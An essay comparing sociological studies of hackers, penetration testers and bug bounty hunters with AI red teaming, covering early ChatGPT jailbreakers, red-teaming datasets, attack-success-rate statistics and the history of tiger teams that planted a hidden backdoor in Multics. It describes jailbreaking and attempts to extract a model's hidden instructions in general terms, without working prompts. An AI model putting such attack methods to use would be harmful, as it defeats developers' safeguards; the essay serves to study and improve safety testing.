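# What studies of hackers and penetration testers reveal about the culture of AI safety testing

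## Exploit hunters, AI red teams and the studies of both

AI safety testing is the work of finding out how an AI system could cause harm, ideally before any harm occurs. Much of it consists of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Companies call the people who make these attempts a red team. The term came from computer security, as did some of the testers. Social scientists have studied people who break software for more than twenty years, describing how they prove that a flaw is real, how they rank one another, how beginners learn, and who hears about a flaw first. Can we use those habits to predict what AI testers will find and what they will miss?

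Any answer depends on how alike the two kinds of work really are, and on how closely anyone has looked at either.

### The trades and their names

Hackers disagree about whom the word "hacker" covers. In *Coding Freedom*, her study of free-software programmers, Coleman (2013) recalls a dinner in Chicago at which she described a speech by Kevin Mitnick, who had spent years in prison or on the run for breaking into computers. One programmer at the table objected that Mitnick was a "cracker", not a hacker. Another told her that this distinction was a whitewash, since hackers and crackers often use the same techniques. This section therefore uses "exploit hunter" to mean anyone who looks for flaws in a system by trying to break it, whether as a hobby, for rewards or for a salary. An exploit is a working demonstration that a flaw can be used to break the system's rules.

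A client hires a penetration tester to break into its systems within agreed limits and report how it was done. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, asked twelve security professionals in Central Europe what such jobs look like. A typical job takes one or two people five to ten days. For example, a company that wants to check a web application its own programmers wrote sets up a separate copy that the testers are free to damage, and they examine it thoroughly and mostly by hand. The limits are tight enough that two interviewees called the work "catalog-based".

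Red teaming began in military war games, where a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. In computer security, a red-team exercise is longer and stealthier than a penetration test. Happe and Cito report that it takes three or four people thirty days or more and is always covert. The team tries to behave as a real intruder would, so it also learns whether the defenders notice. Some companies, such as Microsoft, have their own red teams.

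A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Its scope lists the systems and flaw types it accepts. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few large firms, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now run most of this trade by connecting independent researchers with clients for a fee. In TechRepublic's *Meet the hackers who earn millions for saving the web*, a programmer named Paxton-Fear recalls finding two bugs with no background in security and thinking it was a fluke. She has since found thirty more, which she reports to the companies that wrote the code.

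The word "jailbreak" comes from phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background image or install pirated software, as Inie, Stray and Derczynski recall in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). For a language model, a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Reddit users posted conversations in which it gave detailed answers about robbery. One practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* took up the subject after reading these posts.

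An AI red team consists of people, or AI systems acting for them, who try to make an AI model or product behave harmfully so that someone can study or fix the behaviour. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives an example from interviews in China, in which testers try to get a client's social media chatbot to spread misinformation.

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), there is still no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to judge it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor has since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out in a controlled environment and together with the developers. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, found that most exercises follow the same four steps. The organisers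 gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. The third step nearly always means typing prompts or having a program generate them. Practitioners who had done red teaming in other fields often told Singh and colleagues that calling this "red teaming" overlooks what those fields had learned.

They have a point. A security red team works in secret against a whole organisation, while the typical AI red team works with the developer's knowledge, on one model, in a test environment. Despite its name, the AI red team's work is much closer to a penetration test, which is a good reason to take the studies of penetration testers seriously as a guide.

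### Three kinds of AI safety testing

Red teaming is only part of AI safety testing, and it helps to sort the whole by where the harm would come from.

In misuse testing, the tester plays somebody who wants to do harm with the model and tries to get past its refusals, for example with a jailbreak. A public competition called HackAPrompt simplified this exercise. It had ten levels, each with different obstacles, and contestants almost always had to make a model output one fixed sentence, so success depended only on whether that sentence appeared.

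Tests of dangerous capability concern what a model could help somebody do if it cooperated fully, so testers don't have to trick it. One form is the human uplift study, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as a test of whether people perform malicious tasks better with AI than without it. Researchers might set a cybersecurity task, let only some participants use the model, and measure the difference between the two groups' results. A single alarming answer proves little in such a study, because the participants without the model might have found the same information elsewhere.

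In tests of a model's own conduct, the tester gives the model an ordinary job, such as repairing a program, and watches whether it cheats, conceals a mistake or exceeds its permissions. The tester hopes to see behavior that nobody asked for. Nobody is attacking the model, so there is no refusal to defeat, and often there is no obvious moment when the test has succeeded.

In practice, the boundaries between these kinds of test are unclear. The 2023 order listed harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse together as things a red team should find. Singh and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes reserve the word "adversarial" for malicious attacks and sometimes apply it to any test under extreme or unexpected conditions. So when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model, readers can't tell from the announcement alone which of these tests took place.

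### How good the evidence is

Most research on people and computer security concerns ordinary users. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of ten years of papers, found that only 8.6% of them dealt with experts. The studies of experts vary considerably in method, and each study's method determines which conclusions it can support.

Ethnography is the most demanding method. The researcher spends a long time among the people under study, usually a year or more by Coleman's description, and takes part in what they do. Its great advantage is that what researchers see in the field can change their question. When Coleman arrived in San Francisco in 2000, she expected her main contribution to be about hacker culture, including its jokes, and about how to do research online. Then in August 2001 she joined a street protest over the arrest of a Russian programmer and realised how much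 weight the protesters put on the claim that code is a form of speech. That claim became central to her book. For *Fragile Computing*, Kocksch (2024) went into two German companies to follow their data scientists, but they kept complaining about the security office, "the department of no", and she spent a year on security instead. An interview guide written beforehand would probably not have led either of them to these subjects.

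The long fieldwork has mostly studied groups related to exploit hunters, not exploit hunters themselves. Coleman lived among people who write free software, few of whom break into things for a living. Kocksch's subjects defended systems. Kevin Steinmetz's *Craft(y)ness* comes nearer, since it combines field research among hackers with an analysis of texts, but it covers hackers in general and not paid testers. These works are good evidence about the wider culture exploit hunters come from, but weaker evidence about the daily work of penetration testers.

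Some researchers observe events instead. For *Enacting Expertise*, Shires (2018) attended seven cybersecurity conferences in the Middle East. He describes conferences as an unusual field site because they are short, infrequent and move from place to place, though he repeatedly met the same circle of speakers. Singh and colleagues attended three public red-teaming events. Such observation shows how experts behave in front of one another and an audience, but little about the work they do the rest of the year.

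Most of what is known about paid exploit hunters, and nearly all of what is known about AI red teams, comes from interviews. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that watching people work reveals what they do but not the reasons and trade-offs behind it, which a good interviewer can draw out. But people make their past sound tidier than it was. To guard against this, Inie and colleagues asked people to share their screens and attack a model live, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read their interviewees' published datasets and papers beforehand and built the questions around them. Even long projects can rest on interviews. Tanczer drew on three and a half years of research into the hacker community, but the evidence in the resulting article comes from interviews with industry experts.

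Sampling is a less obvious problem, and perhaps a worse one here. Happe and Cito, Inie and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues all found some of their interviewees by asking earlier ones for names. This is a sensible way to reach a closed community, but it tends to collect people who know one another, so some of the similarity in their habits may come from the method. The samples are also overwhelmingly male. Happe and Cito could recruit only men. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and four agreed.

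The participants also differ sharply in experience. Happe and Cito's testers had worked for nine years on average. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had been red teaming for less than a year, and fifteen of the twenty-two in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study were doctoral students. An apparent difference between security and AI could easily be due to this gap in experience.

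Archives help researchers study change over time, which interviews from a single year capture badly. Goerzen and Coleman used archives and dozens of interviews in *Wearing Many Hats* to reconstruct the hacker underground of the 1990s. Messages and manifestos from the period aren't distorted by hindsight, but they preserve only what people wrote down. That excludes most tacit knowledge, the skill that people can use and pass on by example but can't fully put into words.

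The table lists the main studies, as well as two works on bounty hunters. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, combines interviews with a history of bounty programmes. *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives* (2023) uses mixed methods on a larger sample. Another interview study, *A qualitative study of penetration testers*, covers twenty-four testers.

| Study | Year | Method | People or places studied |
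|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman | 2013 | Ethnography | Free-software developers, mainly in San Francisco and online |
| *Craft(y)ness* | 2015 | Ethnography and content analysis | Hackers |
| Shires | 2018 | Observation of events | Seven security conferences |
| Goerzen and Coleman | 2022 | Archives and interviews | Hackers of the 1990s; dozens of interviews |
| Ellis and Stevens | 2022 | Interviews and history | Bug bounty hunters |
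| Happe and Cito | 2023 | Interviews | 12 offensive security professionals |
| *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives* | 2023 | Mixed methods | Bug bounty hunters |
| Inie and colleagues | 2023 | Interviews with live demonstrations | 28 people who attack language models |
| Kocksch | 2024 | Ethnography | Two German companies, for one year |
| Singh and colleagues | 2025 | Interviews and observation of events | 26 interviews; three public red-teaming events |
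| Ren and colleagues | 2025 | Interviews | 17 people in or close to AI red teaming in China |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 2026 | Interviews | 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets |

### Why almost nobody has watched an AI red team at work

No study in the table involved long fieldwork inside an AI red team, mainly because of secrecy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that companies do this work in confidential settings, and that academic projects usually stay confidential until publication. Their own recruitment reflected this, as three of the sixteen industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of AI red-teamers, suggests that non-disclosure agreements may also stop testers from talking openly, even about the strain of the job.

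Companies have an obvious motive for keeping embarrassing results private, but the security risk of ethnography is a better reason to hesitate. Kocksch points out that ethnographers write down what usually goes unspoken, and that in security such a record could itself amount to a hack. Someone who spent a year with an AI red team would presumably fill notebooks with working jailbreaks and unfixed flaws.

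Still, defenders have let researchers in. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students joined a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. They trained on its tools, worked regular shifts and handled the same tickets as everybody else, until the other analysts came to see them as part of the team. They kept notes on delays, moments of uncertainty and how often people switched between tools, details that few people would think to mention in an interview. A security operations centre also has plenty of secrets, so an AI company could probably admit a researcher on similar terms.

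So far, the evidence about AI red teams consists mostly of what testers are willing to say and what happens at events open to the public. Participants in public events can only test systems that a company has already built, and they don't see how a team inside the company chose its targets or which findings it decided to drop. Ren and colleagues come closest to studying those decisions, because some of their interviewees worked in-house, but these interviewees worked in China, and their experience may not carry over to the large American laboratories.

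### The inference

There is some reason to think that the choice of testers matters. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the make-up of the red team, along with its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available, among the things that can significantly change what an exercise finds, including the range of risks it covers. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that repeating an exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers keep assembling the team in the same way. Neither source explains which failures a given sort of team will overlook. Rewards and training shape what exploit hunters look for, and AI red teams share much of that training and many of those rewards, so they may tend to miss the same sorts of things. If they do, the older studies of exploit hunters might help explain which failures AI red teams overlook.

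## The working exploit as proof

Exploit hunters prove that a system is weak by breaking it. They accept a claimed flaw when somebody makes the system do what its rules forbid. A beginner with a working exploit can therefore win an argument against a professor who has only a theory, because other hunters can run the exploit themselves and don't have to trust either person.

A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the system is sound. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) describes an asymmetry in which people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. He explains in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, that calling a system secure means predicting that it will withstand future attacks, which nobody has seen yet.

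The exploit also does not show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use or how much damage it would do. In conventional software the frequency seldom matters, because the attacker chooses when to trigger the flaw. In *Computer Security*, an article for fellow US Air Force officers, Schell (1979) warned that an intruder could perfect an attack on a similar computer before using it on the real target. A flaw can therefore be urgent even if honest users would almost never trigger it. Schell thought the damage depended on what the computer was protecting, which could range from personal records to the targeting of missiles.

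Because of Herley's asymmetry, new attacks can justify more defences but never fewer. Suppose a company makes its staff change their passwords every month. If somebody breaks in anyway, the company learns that the rule wasn't enough. But nothing could show that the rule was unnecessary, since an account that stayed safe without it may not have been targeted by the right attacker. The only possible response to a new attack is "to ratchet upward", a phrase from Herley's abstract that Schneier (2016) quotes in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*.

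Some researchers want security to rest on something firmer than working exploits. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes many calls to make the field more scientific, including a proposal for a body of laws that would predict the consequences of design choices for any technology or attack. No number of exploits would provide such laws. Schell had reached much the same view by the 1970s, after taking part in many break-ins.

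### Tiger teams and "penetrate and patch"

In the 1960s computers began to serve several people at once, each at a separate terminal. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the American military's concern with computer security to this change, which put one user's data in the same memory as another user's program. The armed forces wanted people with different clearances to share a machine, so the machine had to stop users from reaching data they weren't cleared to see. They tested whether it could by using "tiger teams", groups with official permission to try to get round the controls.

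Schell described only evaluations he had taken part in. The team began as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the system's information, and tried to reach the rest. Every time, it found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM computer that held sensitive procurement records, the testers asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. A General Electric system at the Pentagon left a copy of some passwords in memory, which the testers could easily print. Another organisation worked hard to repair basically the same system and was confident of the result. The testers got round the repairs, and could then also reach classified information on other computers in the network.

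Honeywell's Multics system had the best security design the team had seen. It checked each request before acting on it, but a user could change the request in between. The testers used this flaw to get in and plant a hidden entrance of fewer than ten instructions in Honeywell's master copy, which had 100,000. Honeywell could not find the entrance, even though it knew that it existed and how it worked, and sent it out to every Multics installation. Honeywell later produced a new version that corrected all the flaws the team had reported, but the team broke into it through a hole the corrections had created.

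Schell saw the testers' success as a reason not to depend on them. He attacked the routine of breaking in, repairing the hole and trying again, which he and others called "penetrate and patch". New testers tended to find new holes even after an earlier team had found all it could. Since the holes came from human oversight in difficult design work, the repairs were likely to contain oversights too. Testing every possible program would have taken until after the sun burned out. The designer had to find every hole because an enemy needed only one.

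Schell worried most that a tiger team would fail. As long as every team broke in, nobody could mistake the machines for secure ones. Once a team failed, people would find it plausible to call the computer secure, though as MacKenzie and Pottinger put it, the team might only have lacked skill or imagination. Schell also noticed that most teams concentrated on accidental flaws, which anyone might find, and not on flaws planted on purpose, which lie dormant until their author uses them. This is an early report by a tester of how testers' habits affect what they miss.

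Schell was defending a rival approach whose funding the Air Force had cut off, and he picked examples that helped him. But his account fits what others reported. A study panel led by the consultant James Anderson concluded in 1972 that tiger teams had succeeded whenever they tried, though Schell had commissioned the study. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation who had led an earlier inquiry, later compared the operating systems of the 1960s to Swiss cheese.

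### Proof without an attacker

Schell's alternative was the security kernel, a small set of programs that controls all access to information. If the kernel is correct, the rest of the system can contain mistakes, or even planted backdoors, without letting anyone read what they shouldn't. Because the kernel is small, there was some hope of proving it correct mathematically.

A proof needs an exact definition of security, and the one that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out in the 1970s became the standard. Its first rule is that nobody may read information above their clearance. The second is that a program that can read secret files may not write to less secret ones, which stops a disguised program from copying secrets to where an enemy could collect them. Bell and LaPadula then proved by induction that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change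 follows the rules. Instead of imagining attacks, an evaluator would only have to check that the kernel implemented the model correctly. Schell wrote that such a design would withstand even attacks its designers had never thought of.

MacKenzie and Pottinger's history is largely about how hard that check was. One group in California spent seven years on a "Provably Secure Operating System", whose specification filled 400 pages, and then suggested in its report that the P might stand for "potentially". Another verified between 35 and 40 percent of a kernel and never finished. By one estimate, a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than two hundred such specialists. When the Department of Defense issued its criteria for trusted systems in 1985, even the top grade required proof only that the design matched the model, not that the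 program matched the design. Two prominent specialists in automated proof called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". The first system to earn the grade sold fewer than thirty copies.

A proof covers every attack, but only under the definition of security that somebody wrote down beforehand. For instance, a program with access to secrets could leak them to another program one bit at a time, by choosing when to open a shared file, without breaking either of Bell and LaPadula's rules. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory claimed that their theorem also held for an absurd system that answered any request by reducing everything in it to the lowest classification. People still dispute whether this refutes the model, but it does show why testers were still needed to look for harms that the definition left out.

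Formal verification has since regained some support. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a revival after decades of obscurity, and the National Academies' *Assurance* puts formal verification first among the practices that some vendors and government programmes have adopted.

### What a demonstration can move

Defenders of exploit hunting can reply to Schell that arguments alone had not prompted action. In February 1970, Ware's inquiry set out the dangers of shared computers in a classified report with detailed proposals, but according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, it seems to have produced no immediate response. Schell blamed the report for listing problems and offering almost no solutions. That may be fair, but the Anderson panel, which was part of the campaign for mathematical proof, did offer a solution and still used the tiger teams' successes to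 argue for an $8 million research programme.

Honeywell fixed the flaws the team had shown it. In *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview*, Yost (2012) credits Schell's work with leading to security enhancements in Multics. A recollection on an internet-history mailing list, *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, adds that the National Security Agency's computer security centre later used a repaired and carefully configured Multics as its gateway between a restricted military network and the open internet. Schell was helping to run the centre by then. If the recollection is right, the best-known critic of penetrate and patch came to rely on a system that his own team had penetrated and Honeywell had patched. Hackers later put the same kind of pressure on Microsoft.

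The Air Force cut off the kernel work in 1976 despite the successful break-ins, and Schell complained that officials wanted to see real enemy agents caught in the act. This evidence suggests that a working exploit is a good way to get a manufacturer to repair the flaw it demonstrates, but a much weaker way to get anybody to pay for a different method of building the system.

### The alchemists

The people who set about breaking ChatGPT in late 2022 had a similar idea of proof, but the system they were attacking was much stranger. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them between December 2022 and January 2023, including a penetration tester, several professors, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others proposed "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

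From these conversations Inie and colleagues built a definition with five parts. Red teaming a language model is limit-seeking, because the tester tries to make the model do something its creators did not want. The participants most often pictured the model as a fortress, with walls to get round. It is non-malicious by the participants' own account, though the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit crimes to them. It is manual, because people write the prompts themselves. It is also a team effort, even among people who have never met, because they constantly borrow and adapt one another's prompts.

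Inie and colleagues call the fifth part the "alchemist mindset". One participant compared the work to mixing unknown substances to see what happens. He thought this attitude was healthy because it kept people from believing their own hype about the models. He also rejected the word "toolbox" because you know what a tool does, and said he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions".

The testers who broke into Multics knew why their attack worked, so their exploit came with an explanation of what Honeywell needed to repair. A jailbreak often comes without an explanation. It shows that a particular prompt produced a particular answer, and the developer may know little more than that after reading the report.

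It also becomes harder to tell when an attack has worked. A model that appears to reveal its hidden instructions may have made them up, so some participants set up a model with hidden instructions they had written themselves and compared those with its output. More often, success depended on what the person wanted. Professionals looked for ways the model failed, hobbyists often just wanted it to obey, and many of the tasks had no clear stopping point except output that seemed good enough. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the results, although many felt they should. One participant, asked whether any model would misbehave eventually, couldn't think of a time when his side had failed, and Schell could have said the same of his tiger teams.

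Inie and colleagues say that all of this describes an early period. Formal red teams for language models barely existed when they did the interviews. By the time they published, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models, partly because the community shared them so openly that developers could read them too. Some participants thought the fixes were making the models duller. One described an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition", meaning prose too bland to sound natural. This looks a lot like Herley's ratchet, since each new jailbreak gives developers a reason to add a restriction, but nothing they observe can give them a reason to remove one.

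### From one exploit to a rate

The part of the definition that described the work as manual went out of date fastest. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated the work as a search through a space of possible prompts far too large to cover. The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as recognising known kinds of bad content. The 20 see a single jailbreak as one successful attack among many, and they want to know how many attacks succeed, how varied the attacks are and how much of the space they cover.

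Counting successful attacks requires a list of attacks to try, and the choice of list determines what counts as harm. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and mostly adopted their definitions. The others wrote new prompts, often with a model's help, or collected attacks from competitions and online forums. Personal judgement entered at every stage. One participant chose mainly prompts about illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. A team building a dataset about social stigmas kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another participant removed a hundred copyright prompts from a widely used benchmark because he disagreed with their labels.

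A dataset's size can also be misleading. One participant found that a popular dataset of more than a hundred harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words. A model that refuses all of them has therefore refused far fewer distinct actions than the total.

Someone then has to decide which attacks worked. Tiger teams could usually tell right away, because the computer either printed the password file or didn't. A language model's answer has to be read and judged. Practitioners give most of this work to software because there can be far too many answers for people to read. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. The crudest programs look for harmful words. Others use a trained classifier or a second language model, which may score the same answer differently on different days. Eight of the 22 also had people check some of the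 results.

Some responses are hard for any judge to classify, such as when a model begins by refusing and then answers anyway. Practitioners disagreed on whether an attack has succeeded when a request for bomb-making instructions produces fiction that would never work. One pointed out that only a specialist could tell whether an answer about poison gas was accurate, yet none of the 22 practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. In such cases, the judge can record that the model complied, but not whether its answer was dangerous.

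Nineteen of the participants tested one message and one reply at a time. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook who is using a model, the setting in which they use it, and what happens over a longer conversation. An answer that is harmless to most adults may harm a child, but a judge can't record that difference if the dataset doesn't specify who the user is.

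The result is usually a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as having worked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it a standard metric throughout the literature. It improves on a single exploit because it is at least an attempt to measure how common a failure is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept that the rate can be useful but argue that people often compare rates that aren't comparable.

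They imagine a team whose new jailbreak succeeds 65 percent of the time, against 40 percent for an older one. Before calling the new one better, a reader needs to know that both numbers estimate the same thing. One team may count a success only if the first attempt works, while the other makes many attempts and keeps the best. If a prompt works 1 percent of the time, a tester who sends it fifty times and counts any hit has about a 39 percent chance of recording a success, even though the model is no less safe than before.

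Second, the judge must measure what it is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge a study uses from an ideal one, such as an expert who applies the company's policy correctly. The gap between them matters most when real failures are rare. If a model truly fails once in 1,000 attacks, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless answers, the reported failure rate will be about 2.1 percent, some twenty times too high. Roughly 95 percent of the "successful" attacks will be false alarms. A judge that misses failures makes the model look safer than it is.

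Even with a perfect judge, a test can be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose again that a model fails once in 1,000 tries, and that a red team tests it 100 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that the team sees no failures is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, and it would then report an attack success rate of zero. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, it would need about 3,000 tries.

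A clean result from 100 tries rules out little. A model that fails 3 percent of the time would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. Even if a model fails only once in 1,000 tries, about a thousand people will get a bad answer if a million make a similar request. An attacker who can try 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting one at least once. A clean result is like the failure of Schell's tiger team to break in, except that it is reported as a percentage, which makes it look like a measurement of safety.

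More tries help only if they include prompts that can cause a failure. A failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every prompt has a small chance of going wrong, or that one prompt in a thousand goes wrong every time. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while changing the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Over most of the range, the average success rate hardly moved, but the success rates for individual prompts spread out a great deal. The average alone may therefore not show which situation a tester is in. If the failures all come from one kind of prompt, a team that never thinks of it can run its own list a million times and still find no failures.

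## What earns respect among exploit hunters

The attacks a tester thinks of trying depend partly on which attacks other testers admire. Status, meaning recognition by peers that brings jobs, invitations and trust, often leads to money, but people can have either without the other. A penetration tester may earn a good salary for years but remain unknown outside the firm because clients keep every report confidential. Someone who publishes a brilliant attack without being paid for it may get invitations to speak and a choice of jobs.

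In *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998), Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor studied hackers as a community rather than as lone criminals or addicts. They noticed that people who break into computers illegally must hide their break-ins from the police but tell other hackers about them to earn their respect. Bug bounties and authorised testing have since removed much of the legal danger, so many exploit hunters can now put their names to what they find.

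### Cleverness and credit

The programmers Coleman lived among admired cleverness for its own sake. One of her examples is a single line of Perl, a language known for terse and cryptic programs. The line counts the asterisks in text that the programmer has named "sky", and the comment above it says that it counts the stars. A more conventional version takes about six lines. The pun doesn't make the program work any better, but it shows other programmers that its author had skill to spare. Coleman's subjects mostly wrote software rather than breaking it, but the Institute for Advanced Study's *Hackers, Liberalism, and Pleasure* describes the same taste for wit among hackers in general, including those trained in security research.

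Coleman explains that nearly all code reworks somebody else's, so a programmer can rarely claim a large program as his own. An ingenious trick lets him stand out briefly from a group whose help he constantly needs. Ideally the trick also surprises people, and she writes that a great hack should leave other hackers in awe. This explanation seems to fit exploits well, because most attacks rely on known techniques and inventing a new one is clearly not routine work.

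Hackers also want credit for their work. The programmers Coleman studied listed authors and contributors in files distributed with the code, and used software that recorded who had changed what. *Vulnerability Discovery for All* (Fulton, Katcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a harsher rule for exploit hunters. A bounty programme rewards only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who reports it shortly afterwards gets nothing. Hunters still share tools, answer strangers' questions and publish thorough accounts of the bugs they have found, despite this competition. Once the maker has fixed a flaw, its finder loses little by explaining it and gets public credit for finding it.

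Programmers establish some of their ranking through taunts. One programmer Coleman describes wrote a function that produced prime numbers, added a comment saying readers weren't expected to understand it, and challenged a colleague, Jim Blandy, to work it out. When Blandy did, the programmer replaced the taunt with Blandy's explanation, which he called brilliant. Coleman compares these exchanges to academic peer review, since anyone who insults a piece of code has to be right about it or face a reply. She also warns against treating the taunts as a guide to personality. Karl Fogel, whom she got to know well over five years, once named a function after the "fucking unbelievable" fault it worked around, but she saw no such haughtiness in him in person.

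Exploit hunters have particular contempt for the "script kiddie", who runs other people's attack tools without understanding them. The programmers Coleman studied similarly looked down on people who wouldn't work things out for themselves. Their stock reply was RTFM ("read the fucking manual"). In one exchange, someone asked whether a sound program could take a certain kind of command, and the person who replied RTFM then admitted he didn't know either. Developers who had already earned respect could usually get away with a dull question. Newcomers couldn't, but they often got help at once if their question was challenging.

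Such rebukes were much rarer than help, and Coleman's hackers would help one another for hours at a time. The early jailbreakers constantly borrowed prompts and seem to have been even more relaxed about using other people's work.

### Talks and scoreboards

A conference talk lets a hunter show a break to the people best able to judge it, and it leaves room for showmanship. In 2001 Peiter Zatko, a security researcher known as Mudge, joined a conference panel on handheld computers in a terrycloth bathrobe. He argued that people had crossed a security boundary by doing business on devices designed for private life. Coleman points out that the robe illustrated this argument and also marked Zatko as a hacker among scientists.

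Shires found little of this at the security conferences he attended in the Middle East, which took place in luxury hotels and required formal dress. He argues that security expertise is itself a performance, which people learn by imitating experts until others accept them as experts. The layout of the conferences helped, because companies sold their products from stands in an outer area while the talks took place in rooms further in. Speakers assured the audience that they weren't giving a sales pitch, often from slides that carried a company's copyright notice, and then went back to their stands to sell. In his view, an expert in this field has to be able to do both, and he doesn't call it hypocrisy.

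Most delegates spent little time listening. They worked on their phones and laptops, talked in the lobby or took long cigarette breaks, and panels drew few questions. Speaking apparently brought standing even when hardly anybody was listening. Shires also collected the names of 1,177 people who had spoken at 165 such conferences between 2007 and 2016. Only 96 of them, including four women, had spoken at more than three conferences and in more than one series. His figures show a small circle of regulars, but not whether organisers kept inviting them for their skill or because they were already familiar.

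Contests produce a more exact ranking. In a capture-the-flag competition, players score points by breaking into systems the organisers have prepared. Ten of the 14 people who told Fulton and colleagues how often they competed did so at least once a year. But two of the three who rated themselves as experts, each with at least twenty years' experience, had never entered one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a scoreboard can leave out some of the most experienced people in the field.

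### Good, bad and former hackers

Admiration from other hackers doesn't necessarily persuade an employer. For *50 shades of hacking*, Tanczer (2020) asked people in the IT and cybersecurity industry how they saw good, bad and former hackers. Tanczer uses their sense of which identities, practices and behaviour were acceptable to work out who belongs to the industry's in-group and who remains outside it. Skill could hardly determine who belongs, because a criminal and a security researcher may be equally good at the same techniques.

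Tanczer compares hackers' moral standing to a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. An ant that starts on what looks like the inside of the strip ends up on the outside without crossing an edge. A hacker's reputation may shift from bad to good in the same way, with no clear moment of change. Names help bring about this shift. A summary of one of her talks from the University of Oxford mentions "white hat" and "ethical hacker" among the terms that made hacking mainstream.

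Former underground hackers who looked for security jobs in the late 1990s had the skills but still had to show they could be trusted. Coleman says in the Harvard Gazette's *New Faculty* that a few prominent figures warned employers against hiring them. Peers can judge an exploit by running it, but employers have no similar test of whether its author will behave well inside a client's network, so they rely on reputation and personal connections.

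### Who is kept out

Coleman calls hackers fiercely meritocratic in both belief and practice. Russ Allbery, who reviewed her book, wished she had been far more critical of the idea of meritocracy and had looked harder at who gets discouraged from taking part. He has reason to ask, since 94 percent of the 3,493 hunters that the bounty company Bugcrowd surveyed on its platform were male, and 90 percent were white or Asian.

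Between January and June 2021, Fulton and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 16 people from marginalised groups who look for software flaws. Most were women, and several were transgender or non-binary. They came from the United States, Canada and Europe. Eight described sexism, three racism and three sexual assault, against either themselves or someone close to them. Four felt that other experts didn't take them seriously, and six had trouble getting information from colleagues.

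Some of these problems come from habits that hackers admire. One woman's co-workers wouldn't spend time teaching her because they "figured you should already know this". Many of the men had taught themselves. A rebuke like RTFM may push a beginner with friends in the field towards independence, but a beginner who already suspects that she isn't welcome could easily take it as confirmation. Eight of the 16 described feeling like impostors, and some were afraid to ask questions at all.

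People could also be denied credit for their own work. A transgender woman with ten years' experience said that customers began to question her knowledge after she transitioned. When she demonstrated a technology she had invented, they assumed that somebody had taught it to her. A working exploit may show that a flaw exists, but the person presenting it gets credit only if people believe that they found it.

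Three participants used online names that hid who they were. A pseudonym lets others judge the work without knowing the author's sex or race, and the author can still build a reputation under it. It is much less useful at a conference, where the audience can see the speaker.

Interviews with 16 people can't show how common any of this is, so for *A Survey of Cybersecurity Professionals' Perceptions and Experiences of Safety and Belonging*, Katcher, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 342 people, including 196 men, 128 women and ten genderqueer people. They recruited through professional groups, social media, conferences and a commercial panel, and sought out women and ethnic minorities. They discarded 385 careless or otherwise unusable responses and more than 500 automated ones.

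The results were less clear-cut than the interviews might suggest. Men and women scored about the same on a measure of whether they felt they belonged in the field, as did white, Black and Latine respondents. All these groups scored low on psychological safety, the feeling that one can ask a question or admit a mistake without suffering for it. The average was 65.5 percent, in the bottom quarter of a benchmark drawn from many industries. Security professionals of every group seem to believe they are good enough to be in the field but hesitate to speak up.

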